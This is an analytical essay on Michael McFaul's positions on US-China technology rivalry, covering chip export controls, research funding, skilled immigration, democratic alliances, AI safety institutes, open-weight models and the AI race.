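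McFaul did not discuss chips in his 2020 article, but that is weak evidence of a change of mind, because the broad export controls came later. He could have discussed the subject, since Washington had already cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, but he was mainly interested in whether the Cold War was a good guide to dealing with China. He warned against "only trying to undermine the Chinese economy" through complete decoupling, sanctions or arms races, and the word "only" left room for some pressure.

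Unlike many Americans, McFaul did not lose faith in engagement with China. Some of them had supported trade because they expected it to make the country democratic. In his June 2026 interview, McFaul said he had always been sceptical of that theory, since communist governments have usually fallen through sudden upheaval rather than gradual reform. He supported trade for prosperity, leverage and a lower risk of war, and Xi's repression doesn't refute any of those reasons.

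His estimate of China's abilities did change. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Understanding the Global Showdown Between Autocrats and Democrats*, a podcast released on the day the book came out, he said that when he began writing it, he was more confident about how the United States compared with Chinese manufacturing and Chinese AI companies. He called this "a genuine discovery that makes me worry". This change makes his support for chip controls easier to understand, because slowing a competitor matters more when it is close. But in his summary of the book, *The New Great Power Rivalry—China, Russia, America—Explained*, he writes that Americans now exaggerate the danger and that China is not an existential threat.

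McFaul's biggest change of principle is in his test for cutting ties with China. In 2020 he justified the deepest cuts on national security grounds. He now also cites economic interests, and objects to dealings that give Chinese companies "unfair advantages". This broader test could justify restricting a company that is simply a strong commercial competitor, which may be why he names DeepSeek alongside the Chinese military. In August 2020 he was also wary of bans on Chinese technology and apps, but he now praises the restriction on data from connected cars. This change in tone isn't quite a reversal, because by December 2020 he already wanted deeper decoupling in digital infrastructure.

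On chips, he mostly seems to have applied his old principle of cutting dangerous ties and keeping useful ones to a new policy. The principle is loose enough to apply easily, since someone who holds it can support or oppose H200 sales, depending on how dangerous they think the chip is. His support for the four bills commits him to much more than the principle does.

Controls on chipmaking equipment need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, which also revives McFaul's old doubts about allies. In 2025 he wrote that Trump's treatment of Europe had made it much harder to get European support for confronting China.

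## Does he think democracies must out-innovate autocracies, and can they?

McFaul thinks the United States must stay ahead of China in technology, and that this depends mostly on what it does at home. Export controls may slow China down, but in his 2025 post on Trump's China policy, McFaul wrote that Americans must "do everything we can as a nation to run faster". He is fairly optimistic that democracies can win if they work together, but says less about whether democracy itself would be the reason.

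### The argument from the Cold War

In his December 2020 article, McFaul argued that the United States won the Cold War because democracy and capitalism performed better than the Soviet system, which made them more attractive. The American economy pulled ahead through new technology, which grew out of basic research. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the US government spent heavily on research, and American universities became the best in the world. McFaul concluded that strengthening the United States should matter more than undermining China, so he counted better healthcare, better schools, lower inequality and more patient investors as parts of a smart China policy.

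The Soviet comparison doesn't fully support this argument. The Soviet Union was both a dictatorship and a planned economy, so its failure doesn't show which of the two held it back. China is still a dictatorship but, as McFaul acknowledges, its economy has moved away from communism. If central planning was the main Soviet problem, China may not share it.

The Soviet Union could also innovate, as Sputnik showed. In *The Tech High Ground*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, says the Soviets fell behind because they failed to spread inventions through their economy and armed forces. His explanation suggests that research spending is only part of what the United States got right.

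### Research money and talent

By McFaul's figures, US government spending on research and development peaked at 2.1% of GDP in 1961 and was about 0.7% in 2020. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, the difference is about $420 billion a year. That is seven times what the government gave universities for research in the 2023 fiscal year, which was nearly $60 billion according to Reif, in *America’s Coming Brain Drain*. (Rafael Reif is a former president of MIT.)

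The percentages make the decline look worse than it was. The American economy is about six times larger than in 1961, after inflation, so 0.7% of it pays for roughly twice as much research as 2.1% did then. Companies have also replaced the government as the main source of American research money. But they mostly fund work they expect to profit from, and McFaul is more concerned with basic research, whose benefits often go to others instead of the funder.

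A comparison with China is a better argument for a bigger American research budget than a comparison with 1961 and the space race. AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that China recently overtook the United States in total research and development spending. The association's members would benefit from a bigger budget.

In 2025 McFaul accused Trump of cutting research universities' budgets while Beijing was raising its own. To show what the United States had to lose, he cited a ranking that put 22 American universities in the world's top 50, against six in China, two of them in Hong Kong. Congress then cut less than many scientists had feared. Its budget reduced funding for non-defence research by 5%, according to the Stimson Center's *Reverse Sputnik*, though the administration might still withhold some of the money, as it had the year before.

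Universities can't easily make up the loss. Reif notes that the federal share of academic research funding fell from 61% in 2012 to 55% in 2021, while the universities' own share rose from 21% to 25%. The decline that worries McFaul therefore began well before Trump's second term.

McFaul also wants defence spending to return to Cold War levels. In 1961 defence and research spending overlapped, because much government research was for weapons and rockets. Paying for both today would be very expensive, and he relies on economic growth to make the larger defence budget affordable.

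Immigration would cost much less. The Trump administration revoked the visas of more than 1,800 international students in 2025, then temporarily reversed the decision. McFaul thought the damage was already done, because talented people avoid countries where they feel unsafe. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) says the United States stands to lose its exceptional ability to attract strong foreign students, keep many of them through their most productive years, and turn their work into American research and companies. Sullivan adds that many of the engineers in fields such as AI come from abroad.

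### Joint projects for democracies

McFaul doesn't expect the United States to do this alone. In the 2020 article he proposed a "new union of democracies" with seven technology projects, and cited how American and European scientists worked together during the Cold War on everything from nuclear weapons to computer design.

Two of the projects would help democracies develop technology. One was an industrial policy to get Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung to work together on 5G and 6G networks. The other was joint research on quantum computing, or a shared "democracy cloud" to give researchers computing power. He also wanted secure supplies of rare-earth minerals from a range of sources. The remaining four were common rules and defences: exposing and deterring digital meddling, banning sales of surveillance and internet-control tools to autocracies, adopting the same data-privacy practices, and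 agreeing on how to deter cyberattacks.

Most of these proposals would make democracies safer rather than more inventive. The rare-earth proposal looks strongest now, given China's later export cut-offs. The surveillance ban would be harder to agree on, because American companies would lose sales too.

McFaul has since added AI safety to the list. In the technology strategy he reposted in November 2026, he wants the free world to build on the first international meeting of AI safety institutes, held in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes are government bodies that test what advanced models can do and how they might fail.

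MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that December that their network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain now coordinates the network, which has published guidance on good testing practice. UK AISI (2026), the British member, lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

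Singapore also belongs to the network, although the same party has governed the country since 1959. For this kind of work, a country's ability to test models probably matters more than how it chooses its leaders. McFaul said in his Freeman Spogli Institute interview that rivals should also cooperate to stop dangerous technologies such as AI and bioweapons from spreading, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons in 1968. China isn't a member of the network, so that would require talks with Beijing as well as cooperation among friendly countries.

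### Open models

In his technology strategy, McFaul treats open models as the only way for American companies to win users abroad from their Chinese rivals. His reason seems to be price, since open models are free to download and he expects poorer countries to choose whatever is cheaper.

There is also a political reason to care. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discuss how Chinese models censor their answers. Colin Kahl, McFaul's successor at the Freeman Spogli Institute, gives the example of a student researching the South China Sea. A Chinese model might omit an international tribunal's 2016 finding that China's main claim there had no legal basis.

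McFaul's support for open models is hard to reconcile with his condition that they must not help DeepSeek or the Chinese military. Once a company publishes a model, anyone can copy it. A licence could forbid military use, but the Chinese army would have little reason to obey. Better models make the problem worse, because an American model good enough to win users away from DeepSeek is probably one that DeepSeek can learn from.

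Keeping models closed doesn't fully solve this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire describes "distillation attacks", in which a company asks a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The leading American AI companies and the White House accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a massive scale. Publishing a model would still give away more, because distillation reproduces only part of the training process.

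Open models may also have less of a price advantage than McFaul assumes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was probably the best open model at the time. It is too large for an ordinary computer, so users have to run it in a data centre on specialised chips, almost all of them made by American companies. Moonshot's own cloud service charges $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for K3, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. If users have to pay for computing power anyway, a cheap closed model can compete with an open one. Open models still appeal to companies and governments that want to adapt a model or keep their data on their own machines.

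American companies could compromise by publishing models about as good as the best Chinese ones while keeping their strongest models closed. DeepSeek would learn relatively little from them, and users abroad would have an American alternative. The safety problem would remain, because users can strip the safeguards out of any open model. McGuire thinks that could become a significant risk once open models can hack companies on their own.

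### Is the United States ahead?

The United States leads in AI models by several months. McGuire estimated in July 2026 that China was six to eight months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that K3 performed well below the newest leading models on hacking tasks. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, roughly matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These tests cover only cyber capabilities, but Kahl's overall estimate in November 2025 was also about six months.

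The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had taken from American AI companies. If so, the United States is further ahead in innovation than the models' performance suggests. But its inventions also give it less of an advantage if Chinese companies can copy them so quickly.

The American lead is weak evidence for McFaul's larger argument. Private companies built the leading models, mostly with private money, although they benefited from university research and graduates. Most democracies have no company close to the lead, while China has several. Particular American strengths, such as the country's investors, universities or ability to attract immigrants, probably explain more of the lead than democracy does.

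Kahl also doubts that there is a single race to win. He and Chivvis distinguish five: developing the best models, using AI throughout the economy, getting other countries to adopt it, using it in government and the military, and a "race to the bottom" that both sides should avoid. Kahl thinks the United States is clearly ahead in developing the best models. About 75% of the world's high-end AI computing power is in the United States or controlled by American companies, compared with about 15% for China.

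He is much more worried about turning AI into physical products. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, and the United States about 35,000. Kahl says China already has more industrial capacity than the whole free world. This seems exaggerated if we measure output by value, since China accounts for roughly 30% of world manufacturing, but the robot figures suggest its advantage is growing.

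Sullivan thinks that losing factories eventually makes a country worse at inventing things. Engineers learn how to improve a product by making it, and a country loses that knowledge when production leaves. China first took over the battery supply chain and then moved ahead in battery innovation. It now makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Like McFaul, Sullivan wants more skilled immigration and much more government research, which he would restore to the levels of the 1960s. He would also use price floors, government purchases and targeted tariffs to get more factories built.

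McFaul also wants more high-tech manufacturing, so they disagree mainly about which industries matter. In an essay for the Hoover Institution adapted from his book, McFaul concedes that China may be better at making electric vehicles, but says it is far behind in the contest of ideas. Sullivan considers electric vehicles the sort of thing Americans should be making. The battery example supports Sullivan, because if the United States gives up on electric cars, it may also fall behind in the batteries and motors that robots and drones need, and more research money wouldn't necessarily fix that.

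McFaul's optimism depends heavily on allies. In the CDDRL piece, he says that democracies together are still stronger than the autocratic camp militarily, economically and ideologically. In his reflections on writing the book, he admits he is uncertain about his assessment of China's future power. He also worries about unity, saying of democracies and autocracies in his June 2026 interview, "We're way more divided than they are."

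### Does democracy help?

Two reviews of *Autocrats vs. Democrats* accepted its basic division of the world but doubted some of its policies. Publishers Weekly called the book insightful but some of its ideas "tone-deaf", especially on domestic policy. It thought struggling American voters would dislike McFaul's proposal to encourage companies to invest more abroad to counter Chinese investment. This is a problem for his technology strategy too, because Kahl expects China to subsidise data centres, power and telecoms in poor countries that private American companies would ignore. Walter Clemens, reviewing the book favourably for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, thought critics might object that McFaul's call for more ships, submarines and missiles would lead to a pointless arms race.

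McFaul's colleagues in Beijing told him that the title was provocative. His own account is messier than the title suggests. He describes India, Brazil, South Africa and Turkey as swing states that won't line up neatly with either side, and says that Putin's ideas have many admirers in Europe and the United States. He defends the title by arguing that ideas and types of regime shape international politics, and notes that American foreign policy changed radically between Obama and Trump although American power hardly changed. This is good evidence that leaders and their ideas matter, but not that the type of regime does, because both men were presidents of the same democracy.

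He does not assume that the United States will remain a healthy democracy. In the Hoover essay, he argues that the country can't claim to lead the free world while ignoring undemocratic practices at home. He objects to Trump's expansion of presidential power, the wrongful jailing of immigrants with legal status, and the use of indictments to intimidate critics. His proposed democratic reforms include automatic voter registration, limits on campaign donations, labels on deepfakes, and rules for testing the safety of new AI models.

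McFaul mostly presents democratic decline as a threat to American influence abroad, but it could also threaten innovation. A government that can cancel students' visas without explanation, or punish universities by withdrawing their research money, gives scientists a reason to work elsewhere. Courts and legislatures can protect scientists from such actions, and in the United States they limited some of the damage in 2025 and 2026. China has made rapid progress in AI without these protections, but the United States may need them more because it relies so heavily on researchers from abroad, who could leave.
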